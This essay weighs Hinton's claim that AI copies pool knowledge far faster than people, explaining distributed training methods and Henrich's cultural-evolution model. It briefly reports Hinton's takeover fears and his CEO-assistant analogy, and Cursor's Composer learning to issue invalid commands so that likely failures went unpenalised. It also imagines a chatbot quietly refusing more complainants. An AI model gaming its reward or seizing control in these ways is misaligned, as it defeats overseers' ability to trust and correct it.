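# Human culture and AI-assisted humans as counterweights to knowledge sharing between AI copies

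## Hinton's argument and the reply from human culture

Several copies of one AI model can run on separate computers, learn from different material, and then pool what they have learned by combining the numbers that store each copy's knowledge. People cannot do this. They share knowledge through speech, writing and demonstration, and the learner has to rebuild it from those. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and joint winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has argued since 2023 that this difference is a major reason digital minds will probably surpass human ones.

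One reply, based on human culture, is that Hinton compares many AI copies with a single human brain when he should compare them with a civilisation that has AI tools of its own. People know how to smelt iron, vaccinate children and run courts because groups have pooled knowledge over many generations, and those groups can now use AI as well.

### Weights, training and copying

These systems are neural networks, which are large collections of simple, connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly activity in one unit pushes the next to switch on or stay off. The weights hold what the network has learned. Hinton likes to describe them as votes. In an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he gave as an example of "a little bit of learning" a unit that used to cast 2.4 votes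 for its neighbour to switch on and now casts 2.5.

Hinton gave another podcast host, Yascha Mounk, a fuller example in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. It describes a network that detects whether a photograph shows a bird. One unit has large positive weights on three pixels in a column and large negative weights on the three pixels to their right. If both columns are equally bright, their effects cancel. If the left column is bright and the right one is dim, the unit switches on, which indicates a small piece of edge. A second layer of units combines edges into shapes that might be beaks or eyes, a third combines a beak and an eye into a possible head, and a final unit adds up the evidence for "bird".

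An engineer could set a few of those weights by hand, but not a billion, so training starts from random weights. With these, the network gives roughly even odds on every picture. The crudest way to improve it would be to change one weight slightly, run a few hundred pictures through the network, keep the change if the answers improved, and move on to the next weight. Hinton estimates that this would work but would take billions of years.

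The method that engineers use in practice, backpropagation, starts from the error in the network's answer and works backwards through the layers. In one pass it calculates, for every weight at once, whether a small increase or a small decrease would reduce the error. That list of small changes is the gradient. A single step might move the network from 55% confidence that a bird is a bird to 55.001%, and training consists of a very large number of such steps. (Hinton is careful to say that many people invented backpropagation. He and his colleagues showed that it could learn useful representations of words.)

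Language models learn in the same way, but by predicting the next word of a text. Since the text contains the next word, nobody has to label the examples, and there can be trillions of them.

Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights. People write the program that adjusts the weights, but their values come from the data. In a later interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton called the result "a trillion real numbers and nobody quite knows how they work". The list is still easy to copy. Digital computers follow the same instructions in the same way, so the same weights produce the same network on any suitable machine. If a fire destroys the machine, the owner can restore the network by loading a stored copy of the weights onto a new one, which Hinton calls immortality.

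Brains do not work like this. Each person's neurons behave slightly differently and connect differently, and a brain's learning makes use of those differences. A complete list of the connection strengths in one brain would therefore be useless to any other.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton came to the argument through a failed engineering project. In Sana's *Rethinking AI's power and limits*, another podcast interview, he recalled spending his last couple of years at Google on analog hardware that might run a large language model on about 30 watts, as a brain does. Digital machines use roughly a megawatt. Every analog chip would differ a little from the next, and the network would learn to exploit its own chip's quirks. The attempt made him appreciate that the extra electricity lets one digital computer run what another has learned.

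In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, Hinton argues that engineers can run thousands of copies of one model, give each copy its own dataset, and then average the changes the copies make to their weights. Each copy then benefits from data it never processed. An older analog computer, or an older person, can pass on knowledge only by having a younger one imitate its outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". He made the argument in almost the same words for an earlier lecture at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*.

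Distillation is a form of learning by imitation in which engineers train one network to reproduce another's outputs without copying its weights. Hinton applies the word to conversation. In his account, when someone says a sentence, the listener's brain adjusts its connections so that it would have been more likely to produce the same words. The listener learns more from surprising words than from expected ones. Hearing "fish and chips" changes almost nothing in the listener, while "fish and cucumber" makes the listener wonder what the speaker means. Hinton says this model is simplified and that nobody knows how the brain works out which connections to strengthen.

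Hinton estimates that copies of an AI model can share far more information than people can by talking. He told Bartlett, in The Singju Post's transcript, that a sentence carries "maybe 100 bits" and that two people talking are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.) On another podcast, extracted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that if a model has a trillion connections, its copies exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their weights. That is equivalent to ten billion sentences at 100 bits each, or more than 3,000 years of nonstop talking at 10 bits a second.

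These figures are illustrations, and Hinton uses them loosely. He told Bartlett that digital systems are "billions of times better than us" at sharing information, while the abstract of his 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, has "millions of times more efficient". The rates he gave Bartlett, trillions of bits a second against 10, imply a factor of a hundred billion or more. Counting bits also doesn't measure how much new knowledge is shared. Two copies that had read nearly the same web pages would exchange just as many numbers as two that had read completely different ones, though they would have much less to teach each other. Still, even if Hinton were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the gap would be enormous.

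Sharing is also only part of his case. In the Bristol abstract he calls it "one reason" that large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. Another is backpropagation, which he thinks scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. He told Mounk that a brain has about a hundred trillion connections but lives for only about two billion seconds, so it has many connections and little experience. The largest language models have about a trillion connections and train on trillions of examples, and backpropagation is very good at packing that much experience into that few connections. A critic who showed that sharing between copies matters less than Hinton thinks would still have to answer his point about backpropagation.

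Because better sharing gives digital systems more knowledge, Hinton thinks they "may soon be much more intelligent than us". If such a system ever tried to take control, he argues, people probably couldn't stop it. He is less confident about the last steps of this argument than the first. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he said at a University of Toronto lecture in 2023, "My guess is that they will take over", and added that he hoped he was wrong. Two years later he told Bartlett that superintelligence, by which he means AI that is better than people at almost everything, was perhaps 10 to 20 years away. He allowed that it might take 50, and that training on human data might somehow keep AI from getting much smarter than humans.

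### The reply in four premises

Hinton nearly always compares AI with "any one person". The reply from human culture is an objection to that choice.

1. Human groups pool knowledge too.
2. Pooled knowledge, more than individual brainpower, explains human power.
3. People can add AI to their side.
4. People with AI do at least as well as AI alone.

Therefore sharing between copies gives AI no decisive advantage over people.

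The first premise is that, although talk is slow, a great many people have been talking for a very long time, and they also write things down. Hinton says that all of a person's knowledge dies with them. The connection strengths in the brain are lost, but a proof in a journal survives, as does a technique that a surgeon has taught to forty trainees.

Premise 2 is a claim about what gives people their power over the world. One possible source is cumulative culture, the researchers' term for knowledge that grows over generations because each learns from the last and adds to it. If human power comes mostly from this shared knowledge, a machine does not overtake humanity just by having a better brain than any human, any more than the cleverest person alive does. But shared knowledge offers little protection against such a machine if human power comes mostly from individual brains. The premise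 leaves open whether AI systems can also use this knowledge and add to it.

Hinton accepts much of the third premise. When Bartlett quoted the saying that AI won't take your job but a human using AI will, Hinton agreed, but added that many jobs will then need far fewer people. He thinks a person with an AI assistant may do the work that ten people did before. A human–AI team here means one or more people and AI systems working on the same task, with people making some of the decisions.

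Premise 4 compares the human-AI team with the AI-only system, meaning one or more AI systems that do a task with no human decisions between the assignment and the result. The reply depends heavily on this premise, because someone could grant that humans pool knowledge, that the pool made them powerful and that AI tools improve it further, and still think that the machines would do better without people. The premise is appealing because the team has everything the AI has, plus a person who can always accept the AI's answer. But people also take time, and they sometimes overrule an answer that was right. Hinton would reject the premise in the long run. When Bartlett asked what is left for people once machines have replaced intelligence as they once replaced muscle, he said perhaps some kinds of creativity, for a while, and that with superintelligence "nothing remains".

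Because the conclusion uses the word "decisive", the reply can hold even if people share knowledge more slowly than copies do, provided that people with AI can make up the difference in other ways. This could happen if, for instance, the work is limited by something other than the exchange of knowledge. Premise 4 compares a team with whatever AI exists at the time, so it could be true in one year and false in a later one.

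### What it means to keep pace

"At least as well" can mean several things, and an argument about whether people can keep pace with AI quickly goes wrong if the two sides have different meanings in mind. It can mean that a human–AI team's diagnoses, proofs or programs are as good as the AI's. It can also refer to speed and cost, since equally good work may arrive a month later or at a hundred times the price. To keep pace in the ordinary sense, the team has to match an AI-only system on quality, speed and cost for the same work. A third meaning is that the people in the team still understand what is going on and can change its direction.

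One example of a human–AI team is Hinton's niece, who uses a chatbot to answer letters of complaint to a health service. Hinton told Bartlett that each letter used to take her 25 minutes, as she read the complaint, thought about how to reply and wrote the letter. Now she scans the complaint into the chatbot, checks the letter it drafts and occasionally has it revised, which takes five minutes.

Now suppose the chatbot improves until her corrections no longer make the letters any better. She and the chatbot together would then be much slower and more expensive than the chatbot alone. At five minutes each, a backlog of a thousand letters would take her more than 80 paid hours, while copies of the chatbot running side by side could clear it in minutes. Her manager might then ask her to go faster, and she could do that by approving drafts at a glance. The letters would be just as good, but she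 would no longer know why one patient got an apology and another got a refusal, and she might not notice if the chatbot began to refuse more people.

That last loss bears most directly on Hinton's conclusion, because he fears a loss of control, which good letters do not prevent. He illustrates where it leads with a company whose very dumb chief executive, probably the son of the last one, has a very smart executive assistant. The chief executive says what he would like the company to do and she makes it all work, so he feels great and does not understand that he is not really in control. Hinton presents this as the good scenario, and in the bad one the assistant starts to wonder why the company needs him.

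## How copies of an AI model share what they learn

Hinton's argument centres on averaging changes across copies, which is the ordinary way to train a large language model. One chip would take far too long to process trillions of words, so engineers divide the text among many copies of the network and combine what the copies learn. Whether this gives AI the advantage Hinton describes depends on how much of what each copy shares is new to the others, and on whether the copies keep sharing once the public starts using the model.

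### One step of shared training

The standard technique is data parallelism. Every copy starts with the same weights and receives a different batch of text. A step then goes as follows.

1. Each copy predicts the next words in its own batch and calculates a gradient from its errors.
2. The copies send out their gradients, and the system averages them weight by weight.
3. Every copy uses that average to make the same change to its own weights.

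The copies were identical before the step and all made the same change, so they are identical after it and ready for the next batch. The rule for each weight is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × average gradient

For k copies, the update is w ← w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k, where w is the model's weights and g₁ to gₖ are the copies' gradients. Engineers choose a small learning rate, η, to keep each step short. A gradient points in the direction that increases the error, so the update subtracts the average gradient to reduce the error.

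Suppose two copies share a weight of 1.0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first copy's text gives a gradient of 2, and the second's gives −1. Alone, the first copy would lower the weight to 0.8 and the second would raise it to 1.1. The average gradient is 0.5, so both copies lower the weight by 0.05, to 0.95.

The result is a compromise, so the second copy's weight went down even though its own text would have raised it. Averaging also dilutes what only one copy has read. If one copy in a thousand has a gradient of 2 and the other 999 have 0, the average is 0.002 and the weight hardly changes. So when one copy reads a fact once, the others don't learn it. Training usually has to repeat a fact before the network reliably knows it.

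Averaging works only if the same weight does the same job in every copy. In Hinton's bird detector, one unit might respond to beaks. A second network that started from different random weights could learn to recognize birds equally well but detect beaks with a different unit. Averaging the two networks might then blend a beak detector with an eye detector. So the copies need the same architecture (the arrangement of units and connections) and the same starting weights.

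They also need fast links, because they exchange gradients at every step and no copy can continue until all of them have sent theirs. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) simulates how this dependence affects very large clusters when chips fail. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. With standard training, the simulated cluster did useful work only 18% of the time, or 40% if it could carry on with fewer chips after a failure.

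### Sharing less often

*DiLoCo* (short for Distributed Low-Communication training; Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed that copies can train separately for long stretches. Each copy takes 500 steps on its own share of the text without contact with the others. The system then calculates how far each copy's weights have moved, averages those movements, and treats the average as one large gradient. The update also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, called momentum, because plain averaging without it did poorly. All the copies then restart from the updated weights.

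In the main experiment, eight copies of a small language model with 150 million weights reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Eight copies that exchanged gradients at every step reached 15.30 after training on the same amount of text, with 500 times as much communication. In the result closest to what Hinton describes, the method worked just as well when the researchers sorted the text into clusters of similar material, so that each copy read a different kind.

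Adding more copies helped less and less, though. One copy alone reached 16.23, eight reached 15.02 and 64 reached 14.96, so going from eight copies to 64, with eight times as much text, made almost no difference. Part of the reason may be that such a small network could learn little more.

Later versions cut the traffic further. In Streaming DiLoCo, the copies exchange one portion of the weights at a time while training continues. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that this reduces traffic about 100-fold compared with standard data parallelism, if engineers also round each number to 4 bits. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team removed the need to wait for slow or broken machines. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more influence to copies that have processed more text. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, the cluster did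 useful work 88% of the time, against 58% for standard training that could continue with fewer machines after failures. Models of up to 9 billion weights performed about as well as with standard training. Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, using bandwidth that ordinary connections between data centres can provide.

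Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a much larger model, with 72 billion weights, over standard internet connections. Participants could join or leave as they liked, provided they had at least eight powerful chips. Each one trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each. It saved what it had not sent and added most of that to the next round's changes, so that small but persistent changes eventually got through. An exchange took 70 seconds. The finished model did about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. (Both are far behind the leading models of 2026.)

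Because strangers could take part, a checking program tested their updates on small samples of text and chose which ones to include. It penalised participants whose updates improved the model less on the text assigned to them for training than on other text, a sign that they had copied someone else's work. Averaging updates can mix in errors and fakes along with knowledge, so pooling between copies needs some of the quality control that referees and journals provide for people.

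### Merging and distillation

Copies of a model can also share what they learn just once, at the end of training. Engineers start several copies from one trained model, train each on different material, such as law for one and medicine for another, and then average their weights. This is called merging, or sometimes "souping". Douillard and colleagues treat it as the extreme case of their own method, with only one exchange, and say it works worse than regular exchanges. The longer copies train apart, the more likely they are to use the same weight for different things. This interference may be smaller in larger networks.

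Networks with different architectures cannot average or merge their weights, because the weights do not correspond. They can use distillation, which needs only the teacher's outputs. Hinton's description of distillation as slow fits a human listener better than a digital student. The listener hears only the word that the speaker chose, but a student network can train on the probability that the teacher calculates for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Covenant-72B calculates 262,208 of these probabilities at each position. After "fish and", the student learns that "chips" was very likely, and also how likely "peas" and "cucumber" were.

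Companies that sell access to a model often reveal only the words it picks, so a rival's student network learns from those words, more like a human listener does. Even with all the probabilities, distillation requires a training run, while copying the weights takes only as long as transferring a file.

### Bits sent and knowledge gained

Hinton's figure of 10 bits a second for conversation is too low. Coupé, Oh and colleagues studied 17 languages in 2019 and found that speech in all of them carries about 39 bits a second. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research organisation, explains the calculation. A syllable carries 5 bits in some languages, equivalent to a choice among 32 possible syllables, and up to 8 bits in others. People talk faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so the rates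 are nearly equal. At 39 bits a second, a trillion bits would take about 800 years of nonstop talk, instead of the 3,000 years or more that Hinton's figure implies.

His figure of a trillion bits is, if anything, low for standard training. A gradient for Covenant-72B, at 32 bits per weight, is 2.3 trillion bits. But each participant in that run sent only about 16 billion bits per exchange, less than 1% of the full amount, and only once every 30 steps. The model still learned well, so most of the full traffic would have been redundant.

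Even 16 billion bits is far more than the copies taught each other. In one round a participant read about 12 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 262,208 takes about 18 bits, so the text came to roughly 210 million bits. The participants computed their updates from that text and from weights that everyone already had, so over the whole run the updates could not hold more information than the text did. Sending the text itself would have used about 75 times less bandwidth.

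Updates are still worth sending because every other copy would need 20 minutes to study the text, and an update delivers the result of that study. People have no equivalent. Someone who has read a book can lend it or summarise it, but the borrower still has to read it.

This allows a fairer comparison between copies and speech. At 39 bits a second, one speaker would need about two months to read those 210 million bits aloud. Each copy got the benefit of them in about 21 minutes, more than 4,000 times as fast. It also got the same amount from about 16 other copies at once, while a person can follow only one speaker at a time. Sharing between copies in that run was therefore tens of thousands of times faster than speech. A leading laboratory with hundreds of times as many chips might reach the "millions" in Hinton's Bristol abstract. The "billions" he gave Bartlett make sense only as a count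 of bits sent.

### What happens after release

All of this happens during training, and the chatbots most people use do not keep averaging what they learn after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, explains that developers freeze the weights of a leading model when they release it. Conversations between its copies and users then leave the weights unchanged. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up notes in a separate database. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described language models in use as "largely static".

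Developers have good reasons to freeze a model's weights. Training a network only on new material can overwrite the weights that held its older knowledge, so that it suddenly loses old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Malicious users could also teach a model to be racist if it learned from every conversation. And developers test a model for safety before they release it, but the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in 2026 that those tests may no longer hold if the model keeps changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* is about the same problem. Developers usually let people use the frozen model for months and then replace it with an update.

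One clear exception is Composer, a coding model made by the software company Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company updates Composer's weights as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and scores the model's work by how the users responded. It uses the scores to calculate a change to every weight, tests the new version on standard tasks and releases it if no result is significantly worse. Cursor reported that for a different model, which suggests code as the user types, releasing a version and collecting data for the next update took two hours or less.

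Cursor's method of training Composer is close to what Hinton describes, because a mistake one user's copy makes in the morning can change every user's copy by the afternoon. The reported gains are modest. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The method can also teach the model bad habits. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so those examples never counted against it. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, so Cursor started penalising them.

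### Sharing through text

Running copies of most models can still share text. An AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps) can write what it found to a file that another copy can read. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares such notes with the summary a model writes when it is about to run out of room for text. Both are compressed messages from one run of the model to a later one.

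Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much shared notes can help in *Learning on the Job*. Their agents handled 97 simulated customer requests at a bank, four times each, and could search about 700 documents of bank policy. After each conversation, an agent wrote one rule of the form "when this happens, do that" into a store that later runs could search. Compared with running without notes, Mistral Large, whose weights were frozen, succeeded 1.6 times as often when it learned only whether each attempt had worked, and 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct actions after a failure.

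The notes also worked across models. Mistral Large gained 22 percentage points from notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had written, and Sonnet gained about 7 from Mistral's, even though the two models' weights could not have been averaged. However, the requests repeated, so an agent could do well by looking up the answer from an earlier run, which is easier than applying a lesson to a new request. The three researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system. They cite an earlier study, MemCollab, in which one model's notes could make a different model perform worse than it did without notes.

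In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared text with weight updates as ways for an agent to learn from its tasks. They gave a small model 109 tasks from four settings, such as a single code repository or database, and scored each task before the agent had learned from it. The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time with no memory and 49.4% when it could reread records of its earlier attempts. Adding weight updates to the records raised success only to 51.6%. The records spared the agent from repeating lookups, but also led it to skip checks on the current task. Weight updates helped restore those checks.

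Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) found in *CLaaS* that, on one adversarial task, weight updates carried over better to later situations than text did and led to less forgetting. Text also takes up room in a model's context each time the model uses it, so old notes leave less room for new ones, while knowledge in the weights takes up none. Still, most of the gain in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment came without any change to the weights. This matters for Hinton's comparison because people share knowledge through records too.

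An agent that learns from notes is in much the same position as a new employee with a good manual. Someone must have written the lesson down, and the reader has to find it, understand it and notice when it doesn't apply. But a note can reach every copy as soon as an agent saves it, and sharing it with one more copy takes few extra resources. People can also read the notes, which they can't do with a list of weight changes.

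### Work on continual learning

Continual learning means learning from new experience while keeping what was already learned. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts an agent's learning as continual whether it updates its stored information, its weights or both, so agents that take notes already qualify. It is harder to update the weights of a model in use reliably and without close human supervision.

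Google's Nested Learning gives a network some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that new information doesn't have to overwrite old information. According to the magazine Transformer, a model of this kind with up to 1.3 billion weights beat standard models on several tests. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the magazine that the approach was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, who led the work, and a colleague at Google Research later proposed giving models a "sleep" phase in which they take in new facts.

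In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a language model that adjusts its own weights. They damaged the model, which has 27 billion weights, and it repaired the damage. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thought their paper might come to be seen as a turning point. Repairing deliberate damage is a much narrower task than learning a job over several months, though the repairs improved as the models got larger.

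Success here would not automatically produce the pooling that Hinton has in mind, because copies that learn on the job stop being identical. The weights of a copy that spent a year in a hospital would diverge from those of a copy that spent it in a law firm, and the longer the two went without an exchange, the harder it would be to average them. Their owner would have to synchronise them regularly, as DiLoCo does, or fall back on distillation and written notes.

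### What remains of the digital advantage

Copying is the least doubtful part of this sharing. Every surgeon takes years to train, but once a model has learned a skill, its owner can run as many copies as there are chips for, and each has the whole skill from the start. Outsiders can sometimes copy a model too. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor based Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had made public. Cursor began with everything that Moonshot's training had put into those weights, without any averaging between the two companies' copies.

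Developers can also pool the experience of many copies by training the next version on records of how people used the last one. Whether this works depends on what the records show about results. The code editor Cursor can record whether a programmer kept an edit, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a marriage rarely comes back to report how it went. If a new version takes months to appear, this knowledge spreads about as slowly as it would through new editions of a textbook, although every copy of the new version gets it at once.

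AI copies that share knowledge the way people do still read much faster than people. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, already an old model in early 2026, could take in about 2 million tokens at a time, or 25 novels by Transformer's estimate. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read that much, while a model needs minutes. A thousand agents could each read all the notes the other 999 had written that morning. A person working with them would have to choose a few of the notes, or ask one of the agents for a summary and trust it.

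## How human groups accumulate knowledge

The Ona and Yahgan peoples of Tierra del Fuego, an archipelago at the southern tip of South America, hunted with bone-tipped arrows. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) counts 14 steps in making one. The work took seven tools, four of them made specially for it, along with four kinds of wood and six other materials. The maker had to straighten all the wood, carve barbs into the bone head and attach the feathers, and small errors could make the arrow much worse.

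Hardly anyone, however clever, could work out alone how to survive in an unfamiliar place. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) points to the many explorers who failed to survive because they lacked local know-how. A famous case is Sir John Franklin's expedition of the 1840s, whose crews all died after ice trapped their ships in a part of the Canadian Arctic where Inuit families lived by hunting. Franklin's men had ordinary human brains, a navy's equipment and years to think about the problem, but they lacked the cumulative culture of the Inuit, the skills that generations had built up and taught to their children.

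### Copying and improvement

Knowledge builds up like this only if learners copy well enough to keep most of what earlier generations found out. How well they copy depends partly on what they can see. In an experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, players had to make items by combining resources. Players who could see which combination someone else had used reproduced the item easily, while the others had to guess the missing combinations. Similarly, someone who finds a finished arrow can see the barbs and the feathers, but not how the maker straightened the wood.

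In Muthukrishna and Henrich's account, new ideas come from luck, small improvements and the combination of existing ideas. Percy Spencer discovered the principle of the microwave oven when radar equipment melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Charles Goodyear accidentally touched rubber to a hot stove and saw that it hardened instead of melting. He realised what he had found because he already knew about the rubber industry's problems. At least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each thought of natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus's essays and travelling among islands, so both had the same ideas to combine. Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that they hand-picked these examples, and they know of no systematic study of how often luck or recombination contributes to an invention.

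Most accidental changes make a technique worse. A group can still improve because its members copy people who seem especially skilled, successful or respected, so a lucky improvement tends to spread and most mistakes stop with the person who made them. Nobody has to understand why the improvement works. Washing their hands after using the toilet protects people from disease whether or not they have heard of bacteria.

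Muthukrishna and Henrich call a connected population a collective brain, with people as its neurons. They argue that it innovates faster when more people are in contact, when people copy each other more accurately, and when their results vary more.

More contact can also slow a group's innovation. Electronic Specifier's *More connectivity does not always lead to more complex technology* describes an experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd in which participants developed a virtual remedy for a virus, either by improving one line of work step by step or by combining different lines. People in fully connected groups soon settled on similar solutions and had little left to combine, so they innovated more slowly than people in partly connected groups. *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, by Derex and Mesoudi, reports that an intermediate level of contact also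 works best in mathematical models, because groups lose skills with too little contact and become alike with too much. Derex and Mesoudi suspect that dense networks may still be better for skills that are hard to learn, because learners need to see several demonstrations. Copies of an AI model that average their updates at every step remain identical, so human variety may be an advantage over them.

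### Henrich's model

Henrich put copying, variation and the number of learners into one equation. In his model, N people learn a skill such as making nets by trying to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation tries to copy the best of them.

Two numbers describe how the copying goes. The loss, a, is how far the most common result falls below the skill of the person everyone is copying. The spread, b, measures how much the learners' results differ from one another. The equation is:

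change in average skill per generation = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Here ln N is the natural logarithm of N, which grows more and more slowly as N increases.

Henrich assumes that learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. The average of this distribution lies 0.577b above the most common result, so the average learner falls short of the best person by a − 0.577b. The best of N people starts out about b × ln N above the group's average. According to the equation, average skill therefore rises when b × ln N is larger than a − 0.577b.

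Suppose a is 7 and b is 1, so the average learner ends up 6.42 below the person they copied. In a group of 100, the best person is only 4.61 above the average, so the next generation's average is about 1.82 lower. In a group of 1,000, the best person is 6.91 above the average, so the next generation's average is 0.48 higher. The loss from copying equals the best person's lead when N = e^(a/b − 0.577), which here is about 616 learners. For a slightly harder skill, with a = 8, the two are equal at about 1,674 learners.

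| Number of learners (N) | Change per generation, a = 7 | Change per generation, a = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −2.82 |
| 616 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |

If a population of 4,000 learners shrinks to 1,000, people keep improving at the easier skill, but more slowly, and they start to lose the harder one.

The equation also shows that accurate copying can matter far more than the number of learners. Doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69 to the change in skill when b is 1. Halving the loss, from 7 to 3.5, adds 3.5 and cuts the number of learners needed to maintain the skill from 616 to 19. A small community with excellent teaching could therefore maintain a skill that a much larger one with worse teaching would lose. Variation also helps, even though most variants are worse, because learners copy only the best.

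If a and b stayed fixed, a group below the threshold would keep getting worse forever. Henrich supposes that people eventually replace the hard technique with one that is easier to copy, such as making a one-piece spear instead of a barbed one, and that the decline then stops.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. People on the mainland, 200 kilometres to the north, had almost all of those and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and various nets. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 3,000 years later. Bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools gradually improved over the same period, which fits the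 model if they were easier to copy than bone tools.

About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at European contact. Henrich leaves out the children, and counts only one sex because men and women did different work, which gives an N of about 1,000 learners. Leaving out older people, who rarely take up new practices, lowers N to 800. Before the rising sea cut them off, the Tasmanians had belonged to a much larger network of learners.

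Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians had no use for the missing tools in their climate. Henrich responds by pointing to the Fuegians, who lived further from the equator in similar weather and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. The Fuegians had also stayed in touch with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. People made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make, and they had a rich repertoire of songs, dances and stories. A theory about the loss of difficult skills doesn't explain this change if people lost an easy skill and kept harder ones.

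Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that little depended on a single case, and left the discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper. They added that bone tools were part of a larger set of techniques. Henrich had suggested earlier that Tasmanians used some of the bone tools to make warm clothes, so losing the tools could have meant losing the clothes. That is possible, but Vaesen and colleagues' objection leaves Tasmania as weak evidence for the model, and the argument for population size has to rest on other data.

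### Evidence from tool kits

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the tools that ten island societies used to get food from the sea around the time of early European contact. Islands suit this kind of test because the sea limits how many people can learn from one another. Kline and Boyd scored each tool by its number of working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef counted as 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever as 16. They found that islands with smaller populations had simpler tools. With only ten societies, though, one or two unusual islands could have a large effect on the result.

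Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Kline and Boyd's study and a study of 45 food-producing societies found that population size mattered, and the other six did not. Four of those six found a link only with environmental risk. The risk explanation is that people make more specialised tools when a failed hunt would be dangerous. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) concludes that all the data on hunter-gatherers support this explanation. It also argues that Henrich's mechanism would need implausibly high levels of skill.

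Henrich and colleagues reply that this tally counts some of the same data more than once and omits other studies that support them. They also think the negative studies measured the wrong thing, because N in the model is the effective population, the number of people who learn from one another. A census of one band of hunters is a poor measure of it if they regularly meet and trade with their neighbours. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test, because there is rarely a record of who learned from whom. The two explanations may also be compatible. Derex and Mesoudi think risk determines which tools people need, while population size limits which ones they can develop and keep.

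Another dispute is about whom people learn from. Vaesen and colleagues think learners in small societies copy mostly from their parents, and their simulations show no effect of population size if everyone learns this way. Henrich had partly addressed this in 2004. If learners copy the best person only a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes a tenth as much, but the threshold stays at 616. The objection therefore holds only if people hardly ever learn from skilled people other than their parents, and field evidence suggests they do learn from them. Among the Aka of central Africa, most people say they learned from a parent, but boys and young men also learn to hunt from great elephant hunters.

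Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people would give up a technique just because they had become worse at it. A village whose nets used to catch 100 fish a day and now catch 90 might practise more or accept the smaller catch. Henrich and colleagues answer that some losses are all or nothing, since a bow is useless to people who have forgotten how to make bowstrings. Neither side changed its position, and Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) call the Tasmanian effect a red herring in the subtitle of *Reply to Henrich et al*.

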